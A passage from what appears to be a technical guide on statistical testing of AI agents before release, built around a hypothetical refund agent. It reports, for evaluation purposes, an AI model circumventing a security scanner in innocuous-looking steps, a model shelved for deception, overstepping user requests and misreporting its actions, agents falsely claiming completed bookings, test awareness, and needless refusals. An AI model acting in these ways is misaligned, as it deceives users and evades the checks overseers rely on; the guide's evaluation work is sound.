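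With 52 runs per pairing, they could measure a real difference precisely. A larger model raised the average score by 0.0091, more than seven standard errors, although a single run of each model would still favour the smaller one 28% of the time. When they scored the same programs on flights from a later year, the programs kept only a third of their gain over the starting code. The repeated runs on the original year's flights could not show how much of the gain would carry over.

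*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) shows the same distinction in a software-repair experiment with a pass-or-fail suite. It tested changes to an agent that uses a small model, Gemma 4 E4B. In each of two sessions, the unchanged baseline ran four times on each of 128 tasks. It succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in the first session and 97 of 512 in the second, a difference of 1.17 percentage points. Across all eight attempts, the baseline never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so all the noise came from the other 35.

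One candidate succeeded in 118 runs on these tasks, against 97 for the baseline in the same session, a gain of 4.10 percentage points. That is 2.9 times the standard deviation expected from run-to-run noise, so the two versions very probably differ on these 128 tasks. But the release rule, fixed beforehand, also required evidence that the gain would extend to other code repositories. The limit for the one-sided p-value was 0.025 and the result was 0.04, so Nguyen recorded the gain as not confirmed.

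The candidate had first led a screening test on a separate set of 48 tasks, as had two earlier candidates. Their leads were 6.2, 1.0 and 5.2 points, but their gains on new tasks were −0.35, −0.39 and 4.10. Nguyen estimates that if five variants were no better than the baseline, the highest scorer would still lead such a screen by 2.4 points on average. If the refund team uses its 40 tasks to choose among several prompts, it needs other tasks to test the one it chooses.

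### Comparing repeated runs and related tasks

McNemar's test handles one run of each version per task. If the runs are repeated, the team can use a sign-flip test, which Nguyen also used. For each task, the team subtracts the baseline's number of successes from the candidate's. If the versions are equally good, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The p-value is the share of all possible combinations of signs that give a total at least as far from zero as the observed one.

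Suppose each version of the refund agent runs five times per task, and their success counts differ on eight tasks, by +4, +3, +3, +2, +2, +1, +1 and −1. The candidate then has 15 more successes in 200 runs, a gap of 7.5 points. Of the 256 ways to assign signs to these differences, eight give a total at least as extreme, so the p-value is 0.03. The original single pass showed the same gap with a p-value of 0.45. Repeating each task can make an inconclusive gap significant, but only if at least six tasks differ.

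When tasks are related, the team should flip the signs of whole groups. If the 40 tasks are variants of ten customer stories, the team adds up the differences within each story and treats each total as one result. A p-value below 5% then requires at least six stories to differ, and if only six do, they must all differ in the same direction.

Grouping matters most when a change helps only one kind of task. In Nguyen's simulations, with 200 tasks from 20 repositories, the rule passed a candidate roughly 90% of the time when its gain of about five points was spread evenly. When the gain was confined to four repositories, the rule passed the candidate only 24.9% of the time. More runs cannot show that a change helps in general if it helps in only a few repositories.

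### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A team can sometimes reach a decision before completing all its planned runs. But checking an ordinary 5% test after each of five equal batches raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. A sequential test accounts for these repeated checks when setting its stopping limits.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents after a change, uses three verdicts. An agent passes if the lower end of its Wilson interval is at or above a required success rate and fails if the upper end is below that rate. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. With a required rate of 85%, the result for an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs is inconclusive after 100 runs but a pass after 200.

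When an agent is compared with a baseline, finding no significant drop counts as a pass only if the test had enough power to detect a drop large enough to matter. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

*AgentAssay* can also stop early with Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares two possible success rates after every run. In Bhardwaj's example, the acceptable rate is 90% and the unacceptable rate is 80%. The test allows a 5% chance of failing an agent at 90% and a 10% chance of passing one at 80%. It keeps a running total:

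- each success subtracts 0.12, the logarithm of 0.9/0.8
- each failure adds 0.69, the logarithm of 0.2/0.1
- the agent passes when the total reaches −2.25 and fails when it reaches +2.89

Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail. Each isolated failure adds about six to the number of successes needed to pass. A fixed-size test with the same error limits needs about 100 runs, while Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 for the sequential test, whether the true rate is 90% or 80%. Bhardwaj gives 52 for 90% and 34 for 80%, but the 34 does not follow from the paper's own formula. If the true rate is about 85%, the average rises to around 80 runs, and some tests will take more than 100.

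Bhardwaj reports a larger saving in practice, with an average of 22 runs instead of 100, across four models and three kinds of work. But every agent in that experiment succeeded every time. An agent passes fastest when it never fails, so the 78% saving is a best case. No agent's success rate dropped either, so the experiment could not show whether early stopping would catch a worse agent.

The same experiment summarised each run's tool calls, length and other features in a "fingerprint", and detected changes in behaviour in 86% of fingerprint comparisons. A changed fingerprint, like a rise in conversation length, is only a reason to read the transcripts, because a longer answer or a different order of tool calls may be harmless.

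The stopping rule also assumes that every run has the same chance of success, but some tasks in a suite are harder than others. If the refund team runs its tasks in a fixed order and stops after 22, it never tries the last 18. It can shuffle the order or check only after complete runs through the suite, but stopping early to approve a candidate still reduces coverage. A sensible compromise is to stop early when a candidate is clearly failing and to require the full suite before approving one.

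### Choosing the most informative tasks

A team could concentrate its repeat runs on inconsistent tasks, such as the 35 in Nguyen's experiment, but it would then have to interpret the score differently. A gain of 5.25 tasks is 4.1 percentage points on the full suite of 128 tasks but 15 percentage points on those 35.

It would also be risky to drop the other 93 tasks. Those that the baseline always solves can show whether the candidate has broken something, and those it has never solved may be difficult rather than impossible. An agent with a true success rate of 10% on a task has a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts. The team can keep some coverage of both kinds of task by running each of them once and the inconsistent ones several times. It must average the runs within each task before averaging across tasks, so that repeated tasks do not get extra weight in the score.

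The way a subset of tasks is chosen can distort an agent's score. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared selection methods using published results from ten agent benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, it compared each agent's score on 100 selected tasks with its score on all 500. Choosing tasks of medium difficulty, which best separate strong agents from weak ones, gave a median error of 12.6 points, compared with 3.3 for random selection and 1.8 for taking tasks in turn from groups based on features such as repository and length.

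Selecting hard tasks helps find failures but gives a poor estimate of the overall success rate. When a language model rated the difficulty of tasks in advance, agents failed 53.0% of the tasks chosen as hardest and 27.4% of those chosen at random. The version that rated several aspects of difficulty had a median error of 25.8 percentage points in estimating the overall success rate. A team looking for bugs and a team deciding whether success has fallen by two points should therefore choose different tasks.

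Even the category method was unreliable on small suites. On the 50-task airline benchmark, where it selected only 10 tasks, its median error was 13.0 points, compared with 10.8 for random selection. The refund team has only 40 tasks, so it has little to gain from running a subset before a release.

Whatever the method, the team must choose the tasks before it sees the comparison results. Nguyen simulated a candidate with no real effect and dropped its worst tasks after the test. The candidate passed in 31.75% of simulations on the smaller set of tasks and 40.75% on the larger one, although the rule should pass such candidates at most 2.5% of the time.

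A less obvious version of this mistake is to rerun only the tasks that the baseline failed. The refund agent's baseline failed eight tasks. With a within-task variance of 0.08, the unchanged baseline would solve about three of them on a second attempt. A candidate that solves three may therefore be no better than the baseline, and the team needs to rerun the baseline on the same eight tasks to find out.

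### Errors that more runs cannot average out

Repeating tasks reduces random noise, but it doesn't remove a systematic difference between the conditions in which the two versions ran. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes tests of the same model and agent program under six limits on memory and processing power. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the success rate was six percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones, and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks.

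Raising the limits to three times the recommended resources cut errors to 2.1% without a statistically significant change in the success rate, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Raising the limits further increased the success rate by almost four percentage points while errors fell by only 1.6, so fewer crashes did not account for the whole gain. The agent could now use approaches that needed more memory, such as installing large software packages, so the higher limits changed what the benchmark measured.

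The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised scores by 1.54 points over 227 tasks with ten runs each. Anthropic also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but it did not measure this. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard differences below three points unless the set-ups are documented and match.

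If the refund team tests its baseline on Monday and its candidate on Friday with a shorter time limit, repeating the tests a hundred times will only measure the effect of the time limit more precisely. The team should run both versions in one queue, alternate between them, and count infrastructure errors separately. As a partial remedy for infrastructure noise, the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, averages four runs of each benchmark. It also describes repairs to some task environments, for example where outside services limited the number of requests.

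Faulty tasks cause another systematic error. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. Repairing tasks can change some agents' scores more than others'. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that when the developers of Terminal-Bench revised its tasks, they compared 19 agents on the old and new versions. The overall ranking stayed similar, but one agent gained over seven points more than the general trend predicted and climbed three places.

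Nguyen checked every task by grading a known correct solution, which had to pass, and an empty one, which had to fail. For the refund agent, a script could make the correct changes to the order database, and the grader should pass the result. If the database is left unchanged, the grader should fail any task that requires a refund.

Graders that use a language model add errors of their own. Jarmak gives an example in which a grader and the reference labels agree on 90 results out of 100, made up of 85 passes and 5 failures. Of the other 10, the grader passes 5 that are labeled failures and fails 5 that are labeled passes. Because passes are common, chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, is only about 0.44.

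If the reference labels are correct, this grader passes 85 of 90 good results and 5 of 10 bad ones. If its error rates are the same for both versions, a true improvement of five points would appear as only 2.2 points, even with unlimited runs. Detecting the smaller difference would take about five times as many tasks. Bhardwaj recommends using code to grade results where possible and averaging several gradings where a model is necessary. The team can regrade saved transcripts without rerunning the agent. Averaging reduces only random errors, so if the grader consistently accepts refunds that break the policy, the team has to correct the grader.

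## Writing fixed pass rules for events that must not happen

The retailer wants to stop the release if the refund agent pays a customer who is not entitled to a refund, regardless of the candidate's average score. A fixed pass rule stops the release when a count of such events exceeds a limit. Most of the effort goes into deciding, before the test starts, what to count.

### What to write down before the test

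For the refund agent, the rule might read as follows:

- A safety event is any refund in the payment log that the returns policy excludes, that exceeds what the customer paid, or that went to someone who had not passed the identity check.
- The candidate completes 200 runs, five on each of 40 tasks in which a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids.
- The limit is zero confirmed events.
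- When the grader raises an alarm, an engineer who did not work on the candidate reads the record of the run and decides whether the event took place.
- Nobody reruns a task because it failed.

The definition refers to the payment log because the conversation is poor evidence of what the agent did. Anthropic makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent, which may tell the customer that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. The refund agent could also refuse a refund that it had already paid. A script that compares the log with the policy catches this. The script should read the full log rather than the final balance, since a refund issued and then reversed leaves the balance correct.

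The team also has to decide whether a blocked attempt counts as a failure. If the payment service rejects a forbidden refund, no money moves, but the agent still tried to send it. Counting attempts is stricter, and it tests the agent separately from the payment service.

A check on single actions can miss an event that takes several steps. In July 2026, OpenAI described how a model in internal use had worked around a security scanner in steps that could each look acceptable on their own. The refund agent might make three refunds of 40 on one order when its limit is 100, so the script has to add up the refunds on each order.

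Some events, such as reading out another customer's address, leave no trace in a database. To detect leaked addresses, the team can plant invented ones in the test records and search the agent's messages for them. When a grader cannot reach a verdict, Song counts the run as a failure under safety rules, but under quality rules leaves it out of the calculation and reports it separately.

### Why the rule needs no significance test

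The fixed pass rule sets how many forbidden events the team will tolerate in 200 runs, and the candidate fails if the count exceeds that limit. Unlike a significance test, the rule does not assess whether chance could explain a difference between two versions. One confirmed unauthorised refund proves that the candidate can make such refunds, however many clean runs follow.

Comparing the candidate with the baseline would be far too lenient. If the baseline made no unauthorised refunds in 200 runs, the candidate would have to make six in its own 200 runs before the difference was significant in an exact test.

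The team should still apply the same rule to the baseline. If both versions have the same fault, blocking the candidate leaves an equally faulty agent in use and may hold back other improvements. A confirmed event in the baseline is a problem in the live service, and the team has to deal with it whether or not it releases the candidate.

### What passes at each true failure rate

A candidate can pass with no safety events and still have a safety event rate above zero. If each run independently has a probability p of a safety event, the probability of no events in n runs is (1 − p)^n. A graph of this probability against p is the rule's operating characteristic curve. Factory inspectors use such curves to plan how many items to check before accepting a batch.

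| True rate of events per run | Passes 40 runs | Passes 200 runs | Passes 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 99% | 96% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 67% | 13% | under 0.01% |
| 2% | 45% | 1.8% | under 0.01% |

With 200 runs, a candidate that fails 1% of the time has a 13% chance of passing, and one that fails 0.1% of the time has an 82% chance. The second candidate would make 20 unauthorised refunds a day if all 20,000 daily live conversations carried the same risk. The team can see this from the curve before committing to 200 runs. Working out what failure rate a clean result supports takes a separate calculation.

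The choice of tasks can matter as much as the number of runs. Suppose one live conversation in 50 comes from a customer who presses for a forbidden refund, and the candidate gives in to 1% of these customers, or one in every 5,000 conversations. A test of 200 runs that imitated ordinary traffic would pass this candidate 96% of the time, compared with 13% if all 200 runs involved such customers. The rule should not count runs in which the event could not occur, because they don't test for it.

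The formula also assumes independent runs, and five runs of one task may not be independent. If the candidate makes the mistake only in a particular 1% of situations, such as orders that combine a gift card with a discount code, but always makes it there, then either all five runs of a task will show the mistake or none will. The 200 runs then provide no more information than 40, and the candidate passes 67% of the time instead of 13%. Using 200 different tasks would bring the pass rate back down to 13%. If the team can't write that many, it can at least vary the order details from run to run.

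Testing can stop at the first confirmed event, because no later result can bring the count back to zero, but a pass still requires all 200 runs. A candidate with a 1% event rate would need 87 runs on average instead of 200. Stopping early in this way causes no extra false blocks, unlike repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test.

### Regression tasks that must all pass

A team can write a similar rule for ordinary work that the agent already does well. Anthropic separates capability suites, which should start with a low success rate, from regression suites, which should have a success rate of nearly 100%. As the agent improves, tasks move from the capability suite to the regression suite, where a failure suggests that something has broken.

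If a single failure blocks the release, tasks that nearly always succeed can still block it often. When 40 tasks each succeed 99% of the time, all 40 pass in 67% of runs of the suite. The rule would block an unchanged agent one time in three, or about 17 times a year if the team released weekly. To pass 95% of the time, the agent would need a success rate of 99.87% on every task.

Bhardwaj objects to pass-or-fail testing of agents because a single failure or success may be due to chance. Bhardwaj also cites research on conventional software in which 2–16% of test failures in large projects were flaky, meaning that the same test could pass or fail without any change to the code. Bhardwaj's alternative is a statistical verdict on each scenario, which would take roughly 100 runs for each of 50 scenarios. At $5 to $15 per run for a complex agent on a leading model, one check would cost $25,000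 to $75,000 before any savings from early stopping.

The objection is sound for ordinary tasks, so only some of them belong under an all-pass rule. The refund agent's baseline fails eight of its 40 tasks, so those eight don't qualify. A perfect record can also be misleading, because a task with a true success rate of 97% will pass 20 runs out of 20 54% of the time. If 40 such tasks were each run once, they would all pass only 30% of the time. The team should keep this rule for a few tasks where failure points to a specific fault, such as a missing confirmation email, and judge the rest by their success rate.

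Bhardwaj's objection is weaker against the safety rule. An unauthorised refund may be a rare accident, but the retailer has decided not to release a candidate that makes even one such refund in 200 runs.

### Requiring pass^k in each scenario

A team can also set its limit on pass^k, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed, instead of on the success rate. The same number of failures lowers pass^k more when they are spread over many tasks than when they are concentrated in a few. A pass^k rule therefore suits an agent that has to handle the same request correctly every time.

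Song builds release criteria on this measure. The owner of a business process writes a contract that lists what the agent must do, what it must not do, and when it must abstain from a decision. The team derives scenarios from each rule, and each scenario has several tasks. For rules on safety and abstention, every task must succeed in all of its three to five runs. For quality rules, Song suggests that about 95% of tasks should succeed in all of their runs. The team applies these limits to each scenario separately so that a gain in one cannot hide a loss in another.

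Song illustrates this with invented figures for an agent that approves product reviews and must send any review containing personal data to a person. A developer edits the prompt so that the agent sends fewer angry reviews to staff. Over 200 tasks with five runs each, pass^5 rises from 91% to 95.5% by the example's own counts, though Song's table gives 93.5%. But the new version fails because it approves reviews containing personal data in 3 of the 20 tasks that test for this. A further revision scores even higher and approves no reviews containing personal data in those tasks.

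How strict the 100% limit is depends on the number of runs. Requiring five successes on each of 20 tasks means allowing no events in 100 runs. An agent that exposes personal data in 1% of independent runs would still pass 37% of the time, or 55% of the time with three runs per task. Song calls the safety limits absolute, but they apply only to the test results, and passing does not show that the agent's underlying failure rate is zero.

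Even a reliable agent can fail the 95% quality limit when each scenario has few tasks. An agent that succeeds on 99% of runs has a pass^5 of only 95.1%. If the refund team divided its 40 tasks into four scenarios of ten, all ten tasks in each scenario would have to succeed five times, because nine out of ten is only 90%. This agent would pass all four scenarios just 13% of the time. Song acknowledges that the quality limit is only a rough guide when there are few tasks. A small team would do better to report pass^k for each scenario and reserve automatic blocking for the safety rules.

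### Checking alarms without excusing failures

Grader errors can also block good agents. If a grader wrongly reports a safety event in 0.5% of clean runs, 63% of 200-run tests will contain at least one false alarm. An agent that never makes an unauthorised refund would then fail more often than it passes.

The engineer who confirms alarms can remove most of these false blocks with little work, since 200 clean runs produce one false alarm on average. If the engineer correctly dismisses nine out of ten false alarms, the false-block rate falls from 63% to about 10%. The engineer decides only whether the defined event took place in the flagged run. Whether the event was unlucky, minor or unlikely to recur must not affect the result, because the fixed limit would then become a matter of opinion after the results are in.

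Reading alarms does not reveal the events that a grader misses. If the grader misses one in five, a candidate with a 1% event rate passes 20% of the time instead of 13%. The team can test for missed events by giving the grader records that contain known unauthorised refunds of different kinds.

Sometimes the task is wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. An audit of Terminal-Bench found tasks that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, although the grader looked in only one place. A more capable candidate may be more likely to fail such a task. The team should correct the task, record the change, and run both versions of the agent on the corrected task. Song requires this whenever the tasks change, and also forbids dropping a failing task to make a release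 pass. The team can remove obsolete tasks only after a review.

### When a rerun is legitimate

A common response to a flaky software test is to rerun it and accept a pass. With two reruns allowed, a task that fails one time in five passes 99.2% of the time, because only three failures in a row block it. A suite of 40 such tasks would pass 73% of the time, compared with about once in 7,500 attempts without reruns.

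Repeating a whole safety test has a similar effect. An agent with a 1% event rate passes one 200-run test 13% of the time, but it passes at least one of three 35% of the time. Submitting slightly edited candidates has the same effect if none of the edits changes the fault, and with five submissions the chance that at least one passes is 51%. After a block, the developer should therefore have to identify the cause and show what changed before the team starts a new test.

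Some faults justify replacing a run, such as a server error from the model provider before the agent has done anything, or a test database that fails to load. The rule should list these faults in advance, and the team should replace every affected run, not only those that failed. But if the agent issued a forbidden refund before the fault occurred, the team should keep the run. Developers can repeat a failed run as often as they like to find the cause of the failure, as long as the original result stands.

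If the team will accept an occasional failure, it can set a failure limit above zero before the test. Reruns also let an agent pass after a failure, but they hide how many failures it had.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Users were expecting it in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds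 that the model could fail to accurately report what it had done.

The decision shows that a safety result can stop a release even when the product is strong in other respects and already has a launch date. It is weaker evidence for a limit of zero, because "high levels" of deception implies that some lower level might have been acceptable. The standard would then be closer to a maximum rate than to a ban on any event. It is unclear from Jain's description whether OpenAI set a number in advance or judged the results as a whole.

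Deception is also harder to count than refunds, because it covers many kinds of behaviour. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published for an earlier model on September 3, divides deception into narrower tests, including whether the model deceives users about coding work and how it behaves when its search tool is broken. The card covers obedience to restrictions, such as respecting warnings, separately. The refund team could also use narrower tests. "The agent must be honest" is not a usable rule, but a script can detect when the agent tells a customer it has sent a refund and the payment log contains none.

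The refund team should apply its rule before staff try the candidate on real orders, because an agent that can act on real systems can do damage even while only employees are using it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, places alignment testing and close monitoring at internal deployment, before the model reaches outside customers.

### Arbitrary limits, tuning to the test and waivers

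The choice of 200 runs and a limit of zero doesn't follow from statistical theory, and neither does the 5% significance level, but a team can defend a fixed limit by showing its operating characteristic curve. If the retailer considers a 1% event rate intolerable and wants to catch it at least 95% of the time, 200 runs are too few, and 300 are just enough. Someone still has to decide whether 1% is the right threshold, which is a business and moral judgement. Any finite test can pass an agent that has some nonzero rate of unauthorised refunds, even though teams may prefer not to write down a rate they would tolerate.

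For larger risks, the number in a pass rule needs more justification than a curve can give. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration, because new capabilities bring behaviour that is hard to anticipate. A modest version for the refund agent would explain why the 40 tasks cover the likely ways of obtaining a forbidden refund, and what would limit the loss if they missed one.

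Developers who know the rule can also tune the agent to pass it. They can add a line to the prompt for every failed task until all 200 runs are clean, without making the agent safer with customers who phrase things differently. Song addresses this with a protected set of tasks that developers cannot see. If someone inspects one of them to debug a change, that task moves to the ordinary regression suite and a new one replaces it. If software improves the prompt automatically, Song forbids it from changing the criteria that determine its score.

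Even with hidden tasks, the agent may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses both this awareness and how well results carry over to real use as issues for fixed suites. The suite may also lack tests for the relevant kind of failure. In the July 2026 case, OpenAI's existing tests had missed new kinds of failure in its long-running model. The company paused internal access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. A fixed pass rule protects only against events that somebody has defined, which is one reason to keep watching the agent after release.

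An agent that refuses every refund would pass a rule against unauthorised refunds but be no use to customers who are owed one. The refund team therefore also needs a minimum success rate on legitimate refunds. Anthropic recommends testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not. Song likewise tracks avoidable abstentions, in which the agent declines a request or passes it to a person although it had the evidence and authority to act.

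Finally, people can waive the rule when a launch is urgent. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers severe risks from its models, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The leaders who can overrule the advisory group also answer for the company's commercial success. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of another clause, under which OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was rewriting the framework by August 2026, so these terms may have changed.

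A ban on all waivers would be hard to keep. The baseline may contain a worse fault that the candidate fixes, or a provider may be about to retire the baseline's model. The refund team can name in advance someone outside the product team who may grant a waiver, and require a written reason, an expiry date and a temporary safeguard, such as human approval of every refund. The waiver should apply to one release and leave the limit unchanged for the next.

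Frequent false blocks make this discipline harder to maintain. If an all-pass rule stops a sound candidate every third week, managers will get used to overriding it, and they may do the same when the agent has issued a real unauthorised refund. Removing flaky tasks and checking alarms promptly therefore also makes managers less likely to waive the safety rule.

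## How many clean runs support a claim that failures are rare

Suppose the candidate refund agent completes its 200 safety runs without an unauthorised refund. It has passed the fixed rule, and somebody will want to tell the retailer's managers that such refunds are rare. The number of clean runs mainly determines how rare the team can say they are.

### The highest failure rate a clean result leaves open

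The team needs the failure rate p at which the probability of n clean runs, (1 − p)^n, is exactly 5%. Solving for p gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 200 runs produce no failures, the team can rule out failure rates above 1.5% at the 95% confidence level. At any higher rate, the chance of 200 clean runs would be less than 5%. Any lower rate, including zero, remains possible.

For small p, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Some surgeons were later claiming zero deaths from keyhole operations, which had recently become popular. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use the rule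 for samples of more than 30 patients.

| Clean runs | Exact bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

If 400 customers a day press for a forbidden refund, as in the earlier example, a 1.5% failure rate would mean six unauthorised refunds a day. After only 40 clean runs, the team could not rule out 29 a day.

The bound is one-sided because the team only needs to know how high the failure rate could be. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end instead of 5%, and after 40 clean runs it extends to 8.8%. Either is acceptable if the team states which it used. The normal approximation is no use here because it gives an interval of zero width when no runs fail. Bowyer and colleagues found such intervals in real results from a tool-use benchmark of 20 questions.

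### The price of allowing a failure

A team can set the length of a test from the claim it wants to make. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, it needs ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) clean runs, rounded up. It needs more runs if the plan allows one or two failures.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | No failures | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate below 5% | 59 runs | 93 | 124 |
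| Rate below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The longer tests block fewer good candidates. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of passing the 299-run test for the 1% claim. That rises to 92% with 473 runs and one failure allowed, and to 97% with 628 runs and two allowed. The retailer has decided to allow no failures for unauthorised refunds, but a team might allow some for a milder event, such as a confirmation email with the wrong order number.

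The team has to decide how many failures it will allow before it starts the test. If it plans 299 runs with no failures allowed, then sees one failure and extends the test to 473 runs with one allowed, an agent with a true failure rate of 1% passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Cost soon becomes the limit. At the refund agent's estimated 11 million tokens for 40 runs, 2,995 runs would use about 820 million.

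### Repeated runs of the same tasks

The candidate's 200 runs came from only 40 tasks, so the earlier correction for related tasks applies here. With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the effective sample size is 200 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 67. With that sample size, the formula gives a bound of about 4.4% instead of 1.5%.

That figure is only approximate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against putting an effective sample size into the exact formula, which requires a whole number of independent runs. Kaur recommends modelling the dependence directly, for example with a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies from task to task. For the refund agent's 40 tasks, this model gives a bound of 3.2%. The least favourable pattern with the same correlation, in which most tasks never fail and the rest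 fail about half the time, gives 3.8%. The quick correction is therefore cautious if the correlation really is 0.5.

The team cannot estimate the correlation from a clean test, because the results don't vary when every run passes. It can borrow a value from earlier tests in which some runs failed, or assume the worst and count tasks instead of runs, which puts the bound back at 7.2%. If the 40 tasks are variants of ten customer stories, the worst case is ten independent results and a bound of 26%.

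Kaur found an example of the confusion this can cause in the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card counted prompts rather than responses. In one of the four cases, about half of the sampled responses went wrong. A reader can calculate an interval for the share of prompts that cause trouble, 0.33% to 3.09%, but not for the share of responses that go wrong, which is closer to what users experience.

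### How much a clean result shifts the odds

The upper bound doesn't tell the team how far a clean result should change its opinion of the candidate. Kaur approaches this by comparing two possible failure rates, an elevated one and an acceptable one half as high. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^n

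The new odds that the agent has the elevated rate are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. For 200 clean runs and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.37, so a team that started with even odds would put the chance of the elevated rate at 27%. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.90, and the chance falls only from 50% to 47.5%. Clean runs are weak evidence against rare failures because an agent with either rate would probably have produced them.

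Kaur's formula also gives the number of clean runs needed to reduce the odds by a chosen factor:

| Reduction in the odds | 1% against 0.5% | 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.01% against 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 runs | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Which row to use depends on how much worse it would be to release an unsafe agent than to delay a safe one. If it would be 100 times as bad, and the odds that the agent is unsafe start even, the team should release the agent only after those odds have fallen by a factor of 100.

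The formula also gives the lowest failure rate that a fixed number of runs can address, which is approximately the natural logarithm of the required factor divided by half the number of runs. With 100,000 runs and a factor of only two, this rate is about 0.0014%, or one failure in 72,000 runs. Kaur concludes that no passive benchmark of feasible size can certify safety below that rate. With the refund team's 200 runs, the limit is 0.7% for a factor of two and 2.3% for a factor of ten.

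A single failure also changes the odds. Kaur calculates a crossing rate at which one failure and a clean result shift the odds by the same factor in opposite directions. For 200 runs, it is about 0.35%. Below that rate, one failure shifts the odds more than a clean result does. If the elevated rate is 0.1% and the alternative is 0.05%, one failure in 200 runs multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by 1.8, while a clean result reduces them by only a tenth.

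Kaur writes that with 520 prompts and a 1% harm rate, which is above the crossing rate, a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of one observed failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results favour the safer hypothesis. An agent that failed 1% of the time would produce about five failures in 520 runs, and one that failed 0.5% of the time would produce two or three, so a single failure suggests the lower rate. One failure counts against the agent only at rates below twice the crossing rate. That limit is 0.27% for 520 runs and 0.7% for 200.

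This calculation doesn't give the refund team a reason to excuse an unauthorised refund. It compares two rates that are both above zero, but under its rule the retailer rejects any candidate that makes such a refund during the test.

Kaur applied the same reasoning to eight public safety suites. If one model produces harm in 1% of runs and another in 0.5%, the suites' power to detect the difference ranges from 14.9% for the smallest (250 prompts) to 59.3% for the largest (2,100 prompts). Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts per model, which matches the formula for a one-sided test on separate samples. Bounding one model's rate takes fewer runs than comparing two models, and 520 clean results are enough for an upper bound of 0.57%.

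The audit assumes the harm rates and takes only the number of prompts from each suite. The suites also measure different things. The smallest tests whether a model refuses harmless requests, and the largest is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. Kaur's other results assume that runs are independent and that the acceptable rate is half the elevated one. With an acceptable rate close to zero, 200 clean runs would reduce the odds of a 1% rate by a factor of 7.5 instead of 2.7.

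### Tests that bring out rare failures

A team that cannot do thousands of runs can try to make each run more informative. Kaur's likelihood ratio also applies to a whole campaign in which a skilled tester tries to make the agent fail. Suppose such campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign then reduces the odds that the agent is unsafe by a factor of nine, about the same reduction as 4,400 clean runs of a passive benchmark when the elevated rate is 0.1%. If campaigns still succeed against 90% of unsafe agents but also against 85% of acceptable ones, five unsuccessful campaigns reduce the odds by less than a factor of eight.

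These percentages are illustrations, and a team would have to measure its own. The refund team could plant a known fault in several copies of the agent, for instance by deleting the rule against refunds on opened goods, and record how often testers find it. It should count each campaign as one trial, because a hundred messages from one tester are not independent tests when each is based on the last reply.

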